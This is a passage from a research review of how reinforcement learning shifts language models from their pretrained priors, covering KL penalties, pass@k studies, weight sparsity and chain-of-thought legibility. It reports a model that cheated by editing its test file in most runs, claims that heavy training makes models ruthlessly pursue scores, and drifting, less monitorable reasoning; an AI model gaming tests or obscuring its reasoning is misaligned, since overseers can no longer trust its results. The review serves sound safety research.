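- Byrnes first wrote that he vaguely recalled a share above 50 per cent. He changed this to 20 per cent after a reader reported that an AI system had guessed about that much, and he added that for all he knows the share could exceed 50 per cent.
- Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, disclosed that its Composer 1.5 model used more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining its base. This is a marketing article's second-hand account of one specialised model, although the article generalises it to the leading developers.
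- According to Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, the data supplier Scale AI now works mostly on reinforcement learning. A supplier's order book indicates what developers are buying, not how they divide their computing power.

Reinforcement learning's share of computing at leading developers in 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from about a fifth to more than half, and it probably differs a good deal between models. Epoch AI finds that final training runs account for only a small part of spending on research computing at OpenAI and the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, so the share also depends on whether the total includes experiments. Developers also fine-tune models on chains of thought from earlier reasoning models. This computation looks like imitation, but Byrnes counts it as reinforcement learning when the text came from another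 company's reasoning model, so by his definition, dividing computation by training stage would give too low a share.

### Why share of compute is not share of influence

Reinforcement learning could use a large share of the computing power and still have a small effect on the model. Each attempt at a problem is marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit of information. In pretraining, one token that the model had given a 50 per cent chance also provides one bit. If an attempt runs to 10,000 tokens, reinforcement learning therefore provides at most one ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Byrnes's own estimate is similar: if reinforcement learning took half the training compute, it might supply only 0.01 per cent of the information.

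This calculation usefully corrects the argument from scale, but it can't show how human-like the resulting model is. A reader of Byrnes's post objected that some bits matter far more than others. Knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for takes up information but doesn't affect how a model treats people, while the model's goals might take very little information to specify. Another reader disputed Byrnes's further inference that the change to the weights would be equally small, arguing that training on a successful attempt raises the probability of every token in it, much as pretraining on that text would. Byrnes largely accepted the first objection but pointed out that goals also come partly from pretraining. A base model that continues "I'm cold" with a plan to put on a coat is already doing something goal-like, and access to tools can turn that plan into real action.

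He therefore agrees partly with each side. He thinks that imitation still explains most of what language models can do, and compares reinforcement learning to an elephant in a room that also contains Mount Everest. But he also thinks that abilities created by reinforcement learning come with ruthless behaviour, because the training reinforces whatever raises the score, and that more of this training dilutes the decency models learned from human text. He contrasts this with Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved badly in what he considers a very human way. Based on an online comment, he believes that its developers used imitation alone.

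Byrnes does not know how fast the dilution happens, but he concludes from his own estimate that if a comparatively small amount of reinforcement learning has already caused obvious problems, much more of it is a bad sign. This conclusion depends on reinforcement learning having caused the ruthless behaviour. Showing that it did requires comparing checkpoints, rather than comparing a chatbot from 2023 with the agents of 2026.

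### Pachocki's alien mind

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, who helped to develop its reasoning models, describes AI as alien in *An Alien Mind* but does not attribute this to reinforcement learning. He writes that AI is "grown more than designed", by repeating a simple optimisation step with an enormous amount of computing power. Because this process differs fundamentally from the one that produced human intelligence, he argues, nobody can assume that the resulting system follows human principles or generalises from them as a person would. This argument applies equally to pretraining. He also describes the training of reasoning models as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form chains of thought, which suggests that the training draws out an ability the models already have.

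In a separate passage, Pachocki comes closer to the case against the prior. He says that attempts to make models safe by drawing on pretraining, such as the persona selection model, do not hold up well under further optimisation. When trained hard enough on very difficult objectives, a model with generally "aligned" thoughts can learn to distort them so that they justify whatever achieves the goal. He believes recent cybersecurity incidents involving another company's model probably showed this, but gives no details that would let a reader check.

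He worries about weakening values, but a model's values could weaken without its patterns of thought becoming less human. People who badly want a result also reason their way around their principles. A model that did the same would be dangerous, but its reasoning could remain familiar, and a defender of the persona view could describe it as a rationalising character. Kokotajlo's example of a stretched definition of honesty is ambiguous in the same way.

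### Weak and strong reinforcement learning

Under an intermediate hypothesis, both views are right, but at different strengths of training. Weak reinforcement learning would select among personas the model already has, for instance by making a careful character more likely than an impulsive one. Strong reinforcement learning would find strategies that belong to none of these personas, so it could no longer be described as selecting among them. Supporters of this hypothesis cite the strained language in the chains of thought of heavily trained models such as OpenAI's o3.

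A simple calculation shows why such a change could be abrupt. Suppose a model has two methods for a class of problems and must pick one before it can tell whether it will work. It starts by using a human-like method 99.9 per cent of the time, with a success rate of 80 per cent, and an unfamiliar method 0.1 per cent of the time, with a success rate of 90 per cent. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model, so a smaller β lets the model move further. The best mixture follows the rule

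new weight of a method ∝ starting weight × e^(success rate ÷ β).

| Strength of the KL penalty (β) | Use of the unfamiliar method after training |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.7% |
| 0.02 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 96% |

The numbers are invented, but they show that someone who tested the model only at the two strongest penalties would conclude that the prior largely determined which method it used, and would be badly wrong about the last penalty. If the two methods were equally successful, the unfamiliar one would stay at 0.1 per cent in every row.

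The calculation also holds only if training runs until it reaches the best mixture. With eight attempts per problem, the unfamiliar method would appear in fewer than one group in a hundred, so progress would be slow at first. A method that started at one in a trillion would in practice never appear, whatever its success rate, unless training first favoured an easier method that made it more likely. These numbers illustrate the reply to the AlphaZero comparison, which could hold for some kinds of behaviour but not others in the same model.

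Nobody has established where the change occurs in real models, or whether there is a single threshold. The share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning is a poor guide, because the outcome depends on how strongly the training recipe restrains the model and how much better the unfamiliar methods score. Anthropic lists the effect of scale and training on the persona selection model among the questions it wants studied. Researchers could look for the change by measuring, at many checkpoints from one long run, how much of the model's behaviour its base model still explains.

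*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* argues that the selection picture must eventually fail, even if it is roughly true today. A base model has read no text by a real superintelligent AI, so a model that reinforcement learning made superintelligent would have to extrapolate how its character behaves at that level. Fiction contains many superintelligent AIs, but human writers invented them and could not show what a superior mind would do. The extrapolation might still preserve human values, but resemblance to known characters would no longer guarantee that.

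### What this view predicts

The view predicts that a model's output probabilities will keep moving further from the base model's as training continues, and that the trained model will eventually produce successful outputs that the base model could not produce in any realistic number of attempts. The view would lose support if the distance levelled off while performance kept improving, or if base models given many attempts continued to match the heavily trained models built from them.

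A model's reasoning should become harder to read wherever shorter or stranger text works as well. Byrnes expects this drift because the reward generally ignores the chain of thought, so he takes the fairly legible chains of today's models as evidence that reinforcement learning has had limited influence so far. Readable reasoning after a much longer training run would be evidence against this view, unless the developers had also trained for readability, as DeepSeek did with R1. Even without such training, ordinary language might be an efficient tool for thinking, in which case legible text would be a poor measure of how far the model's internal processes had changed.

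On this view, biases and choices should change unevenly. Human biases that lower the reward should shrink, while those that don't affect it may persist or drift. The view would be hard to defend if human biases stayed at full strength through long training on tasks that penalized them. If they disappeared, that would be only weak evidence for the view, because greater accuracy alone could explain the change. New preferences would be much stronger evidence if no group of people shared them, and if they appeared between two checkpoints and matched what the grader rewarded.

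On this view, reinforcement learning will change the model's persona so that its aims resemble what training rewarded more than what any familiar character wants. Byrnes expects the model to pursue the score more ruthlessly, and Kokotajlo expects the Assistant's original identity to become unrecognisable. Reasoning about how a task will be graded could be an early sign, although ambitious students do that too. The view would be far less convincing if an assistant's traits stayed stable as reinforcement learning increased many times over, without other training to restore them, or if they changed only in ways that could be predicted from the base model's own characters.

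## How far reinforcement learning moves a model from its base

Both views lead to predictions about output probabilities, where researchers can measure drift more directly than anywhere else. The mathematics of the KL penalty gives a baseline for these measurements, which is the distribution that training would reach if it ran to completion.

### What the penalty preserves

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same objective as the earlier example with two methods, in which β sets the strength of the penalty. Applied to every possible output, the rule from that example becomes

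new probability of an output ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β).

Under this rule, two outputs with the same reward keep their old ratio. Suppose a base model answers a problem with a readable correct solution 4 per cent of the time, a cryptic correct solution 1 per cent of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. If both kinds of correct solution earn a reward of 1, training multiplies both by the same factor. Wrong answers become rarer, but readable solutions stay four times as common as cryptic ones at any β. If readable solutions lose 0.2 for their length, the result depends heavily on β:

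| Reward for a readable solution | β | Readable | Cryptic | Wrong | Readable to cryptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 59% | 15% | 26% | 4:1 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 80% | 20% | almost none | 4:1 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 40% | 22% | 38% | 1.8:1 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 7% | 93% | almost none | 1:14 |

At this optimum, a reward that checks only correctness therefore keeps the model fairly close to its base. With a small β, the model produces roughly what the base model would have written with its wrong answers removed. Any further drift has to come from differences in reward between correct outputs, or from one way of working being right more often than another.

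If the penalty is weak, even a tiny difference in reward can have a large effect. Damani and colleagues tried β at 0, 0.001 and 0.01 in two experiments besides the bug-fixing one in the previous section. At 0.001, a reward deduction of 0.01 would turn the 4:1 ratio into about 1:5,500 at the optimum. Real training stops long before it reaches that point, so this figure is not a forecast, but it suggests that penalties of this size do little to keep a model close to its base.

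Some developers also change the reference model from which the penalty measures distance. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes long training runs in which progress stalled while the KL divergence suddenly rose, so the developers restarted with the current model as the new reference. In the worked example, five rounds at β = 0.25, each using the previous round's optimum as its reference, would lead to the same distribution as a single round at β = 0.05. A penalty that looks strict in each round can therefore allow the model to move far from its base in total.

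Many current recipes drop the penalty for diverging from the base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed two of them, DAPO and Oat-Zero, in their own training for *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. Without the penalty, the objective no longer refers to the base model. Any mixture of readable and cryptic solutions then scores equally well if both kinds earn the same reward, but if readable solutions earn even slightly less, an optimal model never writes them.

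The base model still influences the result, because training can only reinforce what the model samples. In groups of eight attempts at the example problem, a readable correct solution would appear in about 28 per cent of groups and a cryptic one in about 8 per cent. The more common kind gets more reinforcement, and in the simplest mathematical model its lead grows beyond 4:1 even though the rewards are equal. The same dependence makes chess hard to teach this way, according to *Grounded Chess Reasoning in Language Models via Master Distillation* (2026), because people have written millions of step-by-step mathematical solutions but rarely explain chess positions like that, so base models produce too few successes to reinforce.

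### Whether the base model could already solve the problems

If training only selects among a base model's outputs, the base model should solve the same problems given enough attempts. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each of two problems on any attempt, and a model trained from it always solves the first and never the second. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 50 per cent and the base model averages 5 per cent. With 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves both, while the trained model still scores 50 per cent.

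Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions that other researchers had trained by GRPO on mathematics problems, with a reward only for correctness. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them on every benchmark. At 128 attempts on Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead. Tests on programming and visual problems gave similar results, although most of those comparisons started from models that had already had some fine-tuning.

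With so many attempts, a model may reach the right number by luck. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest problems each model had solved. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Luck is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass all its tests.

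They also used perplexity to measure how unlikely the trained model's text was under the base model. Perplexity is e raised to the average penalty per token from pretraining, so a perplexity of 2 means that the base model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The trained model's solutions had perplexities at the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions, so they resembled what the base model was most likely to write. This is the most direct evidence here that reinforcement learning leaves a model close to its prior, but it comes from only two problems, with 16 responses per model to each.

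These results support the elicitation premise in the persona selection model, at least for models of this size and training. They are less informative about human likeness, because a model that always writes solutions of a kind its base model could already produce, but only once in a thousand attempts, could be very unlike the typical author in its training data.

Yue and colleagues also found that coverage can shrink. In one of their runs, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell steadily. Making the trained model's sampling more random, to match the base model's variety, recovered only part of the loss.

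In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, so that they could trace what reinforcement learning selects from the pretraining data. Most studies of this kind use Qwen models, whose pretraining includes undisclosed synthetic mathematics and code. Zhao and colleagues mixed mathematical documents with three collections of worked solutions, each in a recognisable format: two used different styles of code, and one used ordinary language. They then applied reinforcement learning on GSM8K and counted how often the models used each format.

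The small models nearly always converged on a single format, usually within one pass through the training problems, though not always on the one they had used most at the start. One model began with 62 per cent of its answers in the first code format and 28 per cent in the second, and ended up writing almost entirely in the second, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, a model with a similar starting mix converged on the first format instead. That format was still less accurate, and the final model performed worse. The larger models tended towards ordinary language.

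This experiment supports the idea that reinforcement learning amplifies patterns from pretraining. However, language models wrote all three collections of solutions. GPT-3.5 and Mixtral wrote the code, and Llama 3.1 wrote the ordinary language. A model can therefore stay close to what it learned in pretraining without staying close to human text.

The effect of the KL penalty on variety is less clear. Zhao and colleagues found that a model trained with a coefficient of 0.01 instead of 0.001 kept some of its ordinary-language answers, and its pass@64 held steady. Yue and colleagues found that pass@128 was much lower with a coefficient of 0.001 than with no penalty. The two experiments used different models and settings, so neither establishes a general rule.

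### Movement in outputs and in weights

Several experiments suggest that models stay fairly close to their starting points even without a KL penalty. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning and others by GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty, varying the settings across dozens of runs. At the same accuracy on the new task, the GRPO copies had moved much less in KL divergence and had kept nearly all their scores on unrelated tests, while the fine-tuned copies' scores had dropped considerably. The KL divergence on the new task accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting.

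A toy problem helps explain why reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation. A small network sees a handwritten digit and has to name any even digit if it is even, or any odd digit if it is odd. Naming 2 for a picture of a 4 is correct, so many different strategies can score perfectly. Reinforcement learning lets the network keep whatever habits already work, whereas imitation forces it to match the labels it receives, however arbitrary. When researchers calculated the labels that would change the network least and trained it on those, imitation caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on how far the training examples were from the model's existing behaviour, and a model that learns from its own attempts starts with examples that are close to it.

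Shenfeld and colleagues conclude in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning is biased toward the solutions closest to the original model, which is probably too strong. The closest distribution that answers correctly would keep every format that yields correct answers, as in the 4:1 example, but the models in *Echo Chamber* dropped all but one. Reinforcement learning seems to move a model less than typical fine-tuning does, but not as little as possible. The experiment in *RL's Razor* also started from an instruction-tuned model, so it does not measure distance from a base model.

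Another way to measure movement is to compare a model's weights before and after training. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) did this with published weights in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, and found that preference tuning and outcome-based training left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of weights unchanged. The figure for DeepSeek-R1-Zero was 86 per cent. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. The researchers also retrained two models, updating only the weights that had changed the first time, and the results were nearly identical to the originals.

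Rounding explains much of this apparent lack of change. The published models store each weight in bfloat16, a coarse number format. As *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains, a single update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size disappears when the weight is rounded. For a weight of 0.5, that is any change below about 0.002. The training software keeps a more precise copy, where small changes can add up until they are large enough to survive rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that most of the weights that seem unchanged have in fact changed when compared at higher precision. It attributes the pattern to a consistent tendency of reinforcement learning to make very small changes to certain weights, and rejects Mukherjee and colleagues' explanation that those weights received no training signal.

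The share of unchanged weights also depends on how long training lasts. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) examined successive checkpoints of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and found that reinforcement learning changed more of the weights as training continued, while accuracy fluctuated. Measurements from a short run could therefore understate how many weights a long run changes.

Even the original figures allow for substantial change. In the model where Mukherjee and colleagues found the largest share of changed parameters, 31.5 per cent of the 7 billion parameters changed, or about 2.2 billion. The changes were spread across nearly all layers and were almost full-rank, meaning that they were not confined to a few directions in the space of possible adjustments.

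### Evidence that training adds abilities

In some experiments, reinforcement learning has produced models that solve problems their starting models could not solve in any realistic number of attempts. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) tested Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on a family of synthetic puzzles that require unfamiliar strategies. The starting model solved none of the puzzles in 128 attempts each. Because there were no successes to reinforce, the researchers trained the model in stages, after which it solved every puzzle. If the 128 attempts covered all 100 test puzzles, the starting success rate was very probably below 1 in 4,000. This is strong evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning can never extend a model's abilities, although the puzzles were built to be unfamiliar and the starting model had already been post-trained.

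The same work summarises ProRL, a prolonged training method from Liu and colleagues (2025), as expanding what a model can do on tasks where its base model performs poorly, specifically two-dimensional letter puzzles. This may be compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, because base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and code and often solve such problems when given extra attempts. They have less relevant knowledge for unfamiliar puzzles, so reinforcement learning can improve their performance more.

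New abilities might also come from combining old ones. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game where players combine given numbers to reach a target, and treated each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and produce trees with shapes they had not seen. The models learned shallow, balanced trees first and continued to struggle with some lopsided ones, so they could reuse the parts they had learned in some new combinations but not all.

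*OMEGA* (2025) reports weaker results in mathematics. Models trained on separate skills often scored above 69 per cent on each, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that required two of them together. Accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a qualitatively different strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

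The disagreement may partly reflect differences in what the training problems demand. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first, then tested models on chains of three. A model with 4 billion parameters scored 69.4 per cent after training on pairs, compared with 40.3 per cent after ordinary reinforcement learning. Larger models gained about 10 to 27 percentage points. The models thus solved chained problems more reliably when training had rewarded them for doing so. But these scores are averages over eight attempts, so they can't show whether the base model would have solved the same problems if given a thousand attempts.

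Results from fine-tuning more generally are mixed. According to Marks and colleagues, Donoway and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, and the models appeared to acquire the ability from scratch. Guo and colleagues (2025), by contrast, found that language models struggle to learn new encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining data. The chess result shows that further training can teach a model a new ability, but those models learned from supplied examples. The main obstacle for reinforcement learning is that the model must first succeed by itself.

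Distillation, in which one model learns to imitate a stronger one's outputs, also avoids that obstacle. In Yue and colleagues' tests, a Qwen model trained on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base model at every number of attempts. R1 was trained partly by reinforcement learning, so a small model can copy reasoning that this training produced. The comparison did not test whether R1's larger base model could already have written the same reasoning.

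Changes inside the network point more towards reuse. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for attention heads that mattered to a model's reasoning only after training. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and the ones they looked for existed before training but became active during it. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning activated many such heads, and most of them stayed active. GRPO activated relatively few, and kept or dropped them as the reward rose and fell. They conclude that GRPO mostly improves the use of existing pathways.

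The evidence that these heads cause better reasoning is weaker. Disabling a handful of them in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 30.0 to 26.6 per cent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Disabling the corresponding heads in a distilled 7-billion-parameter model raised its score from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent.

Work from 2026 has sharpened the dispute more than settled it. The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (June 2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues' conclusion. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes measuring how much a model learns instead of asking whether it gains a new ability. The measure estimates how much generalisable information the model absorbs from training, and researchers can calculate it from ordinary training logs. Drawing out an existing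 ability should take few bits for a large gain, with each further example adding less information. Teaching a new ability should take many bits, and the amount per example may rise for a while as the ability forms. So far only theory and toy models support the measure, and researchers would still have to adapt it to reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own examples.

### Why a small distance can hide a large change

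KL divergence measures how much probability has moved, regardless of what the text means. In the worked example, a model that always answers correctly and keeps the original 4:1 mixture of readable to cryptic solutions has a divergence of about 3.0 from its base. A model that writes cryptic solutions 93 per cent of the time has a divergence of about 4.3. Most of the divergence in both cases comes from giving up wrong answers, so it is a poor measure of how easily people can follow a model's work.

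The divergence also depends on which model's outputs it is averaged over. The penalty uses the trained model's outputs, so it grows when that model writes things its base rarely wrote. *RL's Razor* uses the original model's outputs, so its measure grows when the trained model stops writing what the original wrote. Suppose a strange kind of output rises from one in a million to one in twenty, and the model otherwise stays the same. The divergence is about 0.49 by the first measure but only 0.05 by the second. The second measure is therefore useful for studying forgetting but poor at detecting rare new behaviour.

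Averaging divergence over a long output can also hide an important change. If a model writes 2,000 tokens and its behaviour changes at only one of them, where a choice that used to have a 1 per cent chance becomes certain, the total divergence is 4.6 but the average per token is just 0.0023, even though that token might begin a line that disables a test.

In July 2026, Damani and colleagues reported a similar result with a version of Countdown in which the model could cheat. The model had to return one file with its solution and another with the unaltered test, but it could also earn the reward by altering the test. With plain outcome-based reinforcement learning, the model abandoned the arithmetic and edited the test. It cheated more than 96 per cent of the time at every strength of KL penalty they tried. They explain that cheating outputs reuse many tokens and local patterns from the starting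 model, so the divergence can stay low.

The penalty may also have been too weak to prevent the cheating. At β = 0.01, the strongest setting they tried, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of an output with a reward of 1 over one with a reward of 0 by e¹⁰⁰. Hardly any starting probability is small enough to offset that. A much stronger penalty might have prevented the cheating, but it would also have held back learning of the intended task.

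Their own remedy, VARL, adds the network described earlier, which learns to distinguish example outputs from the model's. It reduced cheating to 1 per cent and raised true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent, close to the result of training with a test that the model could not alter. However, the examples came from OpenAI's o4-mini, and a tenth of them contained cheating. The experiment therefore shows that training can keep a model close to a set of mostly honest examples, but it provides little evidence about whether the model's outputs stay close to human text.

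In an experiment on stories, Damani and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 25,000 stories by Reddit users, then trained it to write stories that another language model would prefer to human ones. Over half of the resulting stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10 per cent of the human ones, and about 30 per cent were overwritten, a fault almost absent from the other groups of stories. The model's output also became less varied. Because the reward was based on the judge model's preferences rather than a check of correctness, this drift may partly reflect those preferences. Still, the experiment shows that style can shift considerably when nothing in the reward preserves it.

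With VARL, the stories stayed closer to the human ones in tone and variety, and won 22 per cent of comparisons with them, up from 2 per cent. Plain reinforcement learning won slightly more often, so the remedy cost a little of the measured reward. It also has practical costs:

- Developers need thousands of examples of the behaviour they want, and a second network that trains alongside the first.
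- They have to choose which features the second network sees. When it read whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung widely during training.
- Training two networks against each other tends to be unstable, which the researchers say they reduced but did not eliminate.

A few altered weights can have large effects for a similar reason. The number of changed weights does not measure what they control, and changing how a model chooses between two approaches might involve far fewer weights than carrying out either one. The cheating model and an honest one could share nearly all their knowledge of arithmetic and Python.

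### The amount of training behind the evidence

Most of these studies used much less reinforcement learning than leading developers do. The models in *Echo Chamber* have at most a billion parameters and were trained mainly on school mathematics. One of the programming models Yue and colleagues tested was trained on 12,000 problems for 832 steps, less than a tenth of the number DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, a model from January 2025.

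Reinforcement learning on large language models is expensive and hard to run until it converges, which is partly why Shenfeld and colleagues built their toy problem. Few developers also publish the checkpoints needed for a comparison. Researchers therefore work with small open models and the training recipes they can afford.

Something other than the KL penalty seems to keep these models close to their starting points. The models in *RL's Razor* stayed close without the penalty, Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they removed it, and Mukherjee and colleagues found that it had little effect on how many weights changed. The more likely causes are that models learn from their own samples and that training ends fairly early. Longer training weakens both, because after enough updates the samples come from a model that has already moved away from the base.

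Yue and colleagues leave open whether much more training would take models beyond what their bases can do, and suggest that better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might. Current agents are trained in conditions more like these than the models they tested were. Within individual runs, models mostly seemed to move further from their bases as training continued. Coverage kept narrowing, more weights changed, and the divergence sometimes rose sharply. But narrowing alone can raise the divergence, so the rise is not by itself evidence of new abilities.

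## Whether chains of thought stay in human language

Chains of thought should stay mostly readable if human text keeps shaping reasoning models, but should become harder to read as training continues if reinforcement learning pulls the models away from it. Testing either prediction requires distinguishing two properties.

Legibility is how easily a person can read a chain of thought. Monitorability is how well a reader can use it to predict or detect what the model does. A passage in Chinese is illegible to someone who knows only English, but a translation recovers nearly all of its meaning. A passage in fluent English, however, may omit the consideration that determined the answer.

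### Mixed languages in R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes this to the base model's pretraining, which covered several languages but mainly those two. If so, the model was drawing on human text in both, and the reward did not favor using only one. Many of its other changes in wording were ordinary. Three people listed ten words that signal reflection, such as "however", "mistake" and "check", and R1-Zero came to use them five to seven times as often as at the start of training.

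For R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward to the rest of the reward:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought.

Leaving aside the format reward, a correct answer then earns 2 if its chain is all English and 1.9 if its chain is one-tenth Chinese. GRPO magnifies this small difference by dividing by the standard deviation. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, and one chain is one-tenth Chinese while the rest are all English, the mixed-language attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. A single wrong answer among eight gets the same advantage when only correctness counts. On problems that the model already solves reliably, training therefore selects mainly for language.

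DeepSeek tested the effect of the language reward on a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. Without the reward, the model's reasoning became less and less consistent in language as training went on, even though the model had learned from DeepSeek's readable cold-start examples before reinforcement learning began. With the reward, consistency held steady, math scores were about the same, and programming scores fell slightly. DeepSeek accepted the lower programming scores for the sake of readability. The experiment is small, but it has a proper control.

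Mixing languages is uncommon when the question is in English. In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) identified the language of each line of reasoning in 12 models and measured mixing as entropy, which is zero when all lines are in the same language and rises as they spread over several. On logic puzzles, R1's entropy was 0.02 for English questions and 0.48 for French ones. Entropy mostly rose as the puzzles got harder. Final answers mostly stayed in the language of the question, which makes sense if training rewards the answer and doesn't constrain the reasoning.

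Models can also pick up language mixing through imitation. Llama-3.3-70B averaged 0.07 across six languages, and the version that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's outputs averaged 0.23. DeepSeek did not train that version with reinforcement learning, so language mixing in a finished model does not prove that reinforcement learning caused it.

Researchers have not settled whether mixing languages helps a model reason. Wang and colleagues found that forcing models to reason in Latin or Chinese characters, by blocking other scripts, raised accuracy considerably in some cases. They also found that the scripts in the written reasoning closely matched those they could decode from the model's internal representations. Both results suggest that models reason better in the languages they know best, and that some switching is a move towards those languages.

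### The pull towards English

*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) tests this with checkpoints. The researchers translated GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, into Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai and Ukrainian, and used GRPO to train three small instruction-tuned models on the translations. They then measured the share of words in each chain of thought that were in the script of the question's language.

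The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on the Ukrainian problems. It got a sample problem wrong at step 100, when it reasoned in Ukrainian, and right at step 200, when it reasoned in English. Over roughly the same stretch of training, its accuracy jumped and Ukrainian almost vanished from its reasoning. The researchers use the term "cross-lingual collapse" for cases like this, where the chain of thought reverts to the language that dominated pretraining while performance rises.

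The researchers attribute the shift to English to how training samples attempts. The model occasionally switches to English, and because it reasons better in English, those attempts succeed more often. GRPO reinforces the whole attempt, including the first English word, so the next batch contains more English. Harder problems speed this up. After 2,000 steps on GSM8K alone, Qwen-2.5-1.5B kept 94 per cent of its words in Korean, but only 14.5 per cent when the researchers mixed in harder problems.

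The reward had no explicit term for English, so the preference for English came from earlier training. Cross-lingual collapse therefore supports the view that pretraining keeps shaping reasoning, even though a reader of Ukrainian would see the switch to English as a sharp departure. As in the earlier example of the two methods, reinforcement learning made a rare but higher-scoring way of working the normal one.

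English was less necessary than the collapse suggests. The researchers tried several ways to keep Llama reasoning in Ukrainian, and it still improved:

| Training of Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy on Ukrainian GSM8K | Ukrainian words | English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 53.8% | 82.9% | 16.0% |
| GRPO on Ukrainian problems | 70.9% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| The same, avoiding the least likely tokens when sampling | 64.2% | 81.9% | 11.2% |
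| GRPO on problems in four languages | 63.5% | 79.6% | 19.0% |

About ten of the seventeen points of improvement remained without the language switch. A language-consistency reward also kept the reasoning in Ukrainian, with a modest loss of accuracy.

A language's share of the pretraining text also does not fully determine whether a model collapses into English. Llama collapsed in Ukrainian but kept 84 per cent of its words in Thai, where it still gained 16 points. Qwen collapsed in Thai but stayed almost wholly in Ukrainian. Chance may have decided some of these outcomes, since only one run is reported for each pair of model and language, and a few lucky English attempts early in training are enough to start the collapse.

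Another limitation of counting scripts is that a chain of thought made of English words in a meaningless order would score as perfect English.

### Jozdien's legibility scores

In 2025 Arun Jose, who writes as Jozdien, gave 14 models questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and had GPT-4o grade how hard their reasoning was to read. A score of 1 meant fully legible text, and he considers anything above 5 fairly difficult to monitor. Ten of the models were reasoning models, including R1-Zero, R1, Alibaba's QwQ and six versions of Claude.

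| Model | Average illegibility score |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 4.59 |
| R1 | 4.30 |
| QwQ | 3.78 |
| Models distilled from R1 | about 3.3 |

Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote illegible passages. Their reasoning usually began clearly, became stranger as it went on, and returned to normal prose for the final answer. In one attempt at a chemistry problem, R1 wrote "the benz Sibelius" in place of "benzyne". DeepSeek-V3 almost never wrote like this, and Jozdien concludes that reinforcement learning probably caused the illegibility. This comparison has the weakness described earlier, since V3 had itself learned from an R1-series model.

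Jozdien then tested whether the strange passages helped the model answer. He cut QwQ's reasoning at the point where it became illegible and made the model answer from what remained. Wrong answers rose by 36 per cent. The cut also removed everything that came later, including any readable steps, so the rise may not be due to losing the illegible text. Cutting equally long readable chains at the same point would show how much of the rise comes from having less reasoning of any kind.

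His other test avoids that problem. He drew 100 answers from QwQ to each question and checked whether the less legible attempts were right more often. The average correlation was 0.061, close to zero. If the strange text were a more powerful way of thinking, those attempts should have been right more often. Jozdien prefers the explanation of "vestigial reasoning", in which training reinforces tokens because they happened to precede a useful step, and the model comes to depend on them as cues even though they add nothing to the argument.

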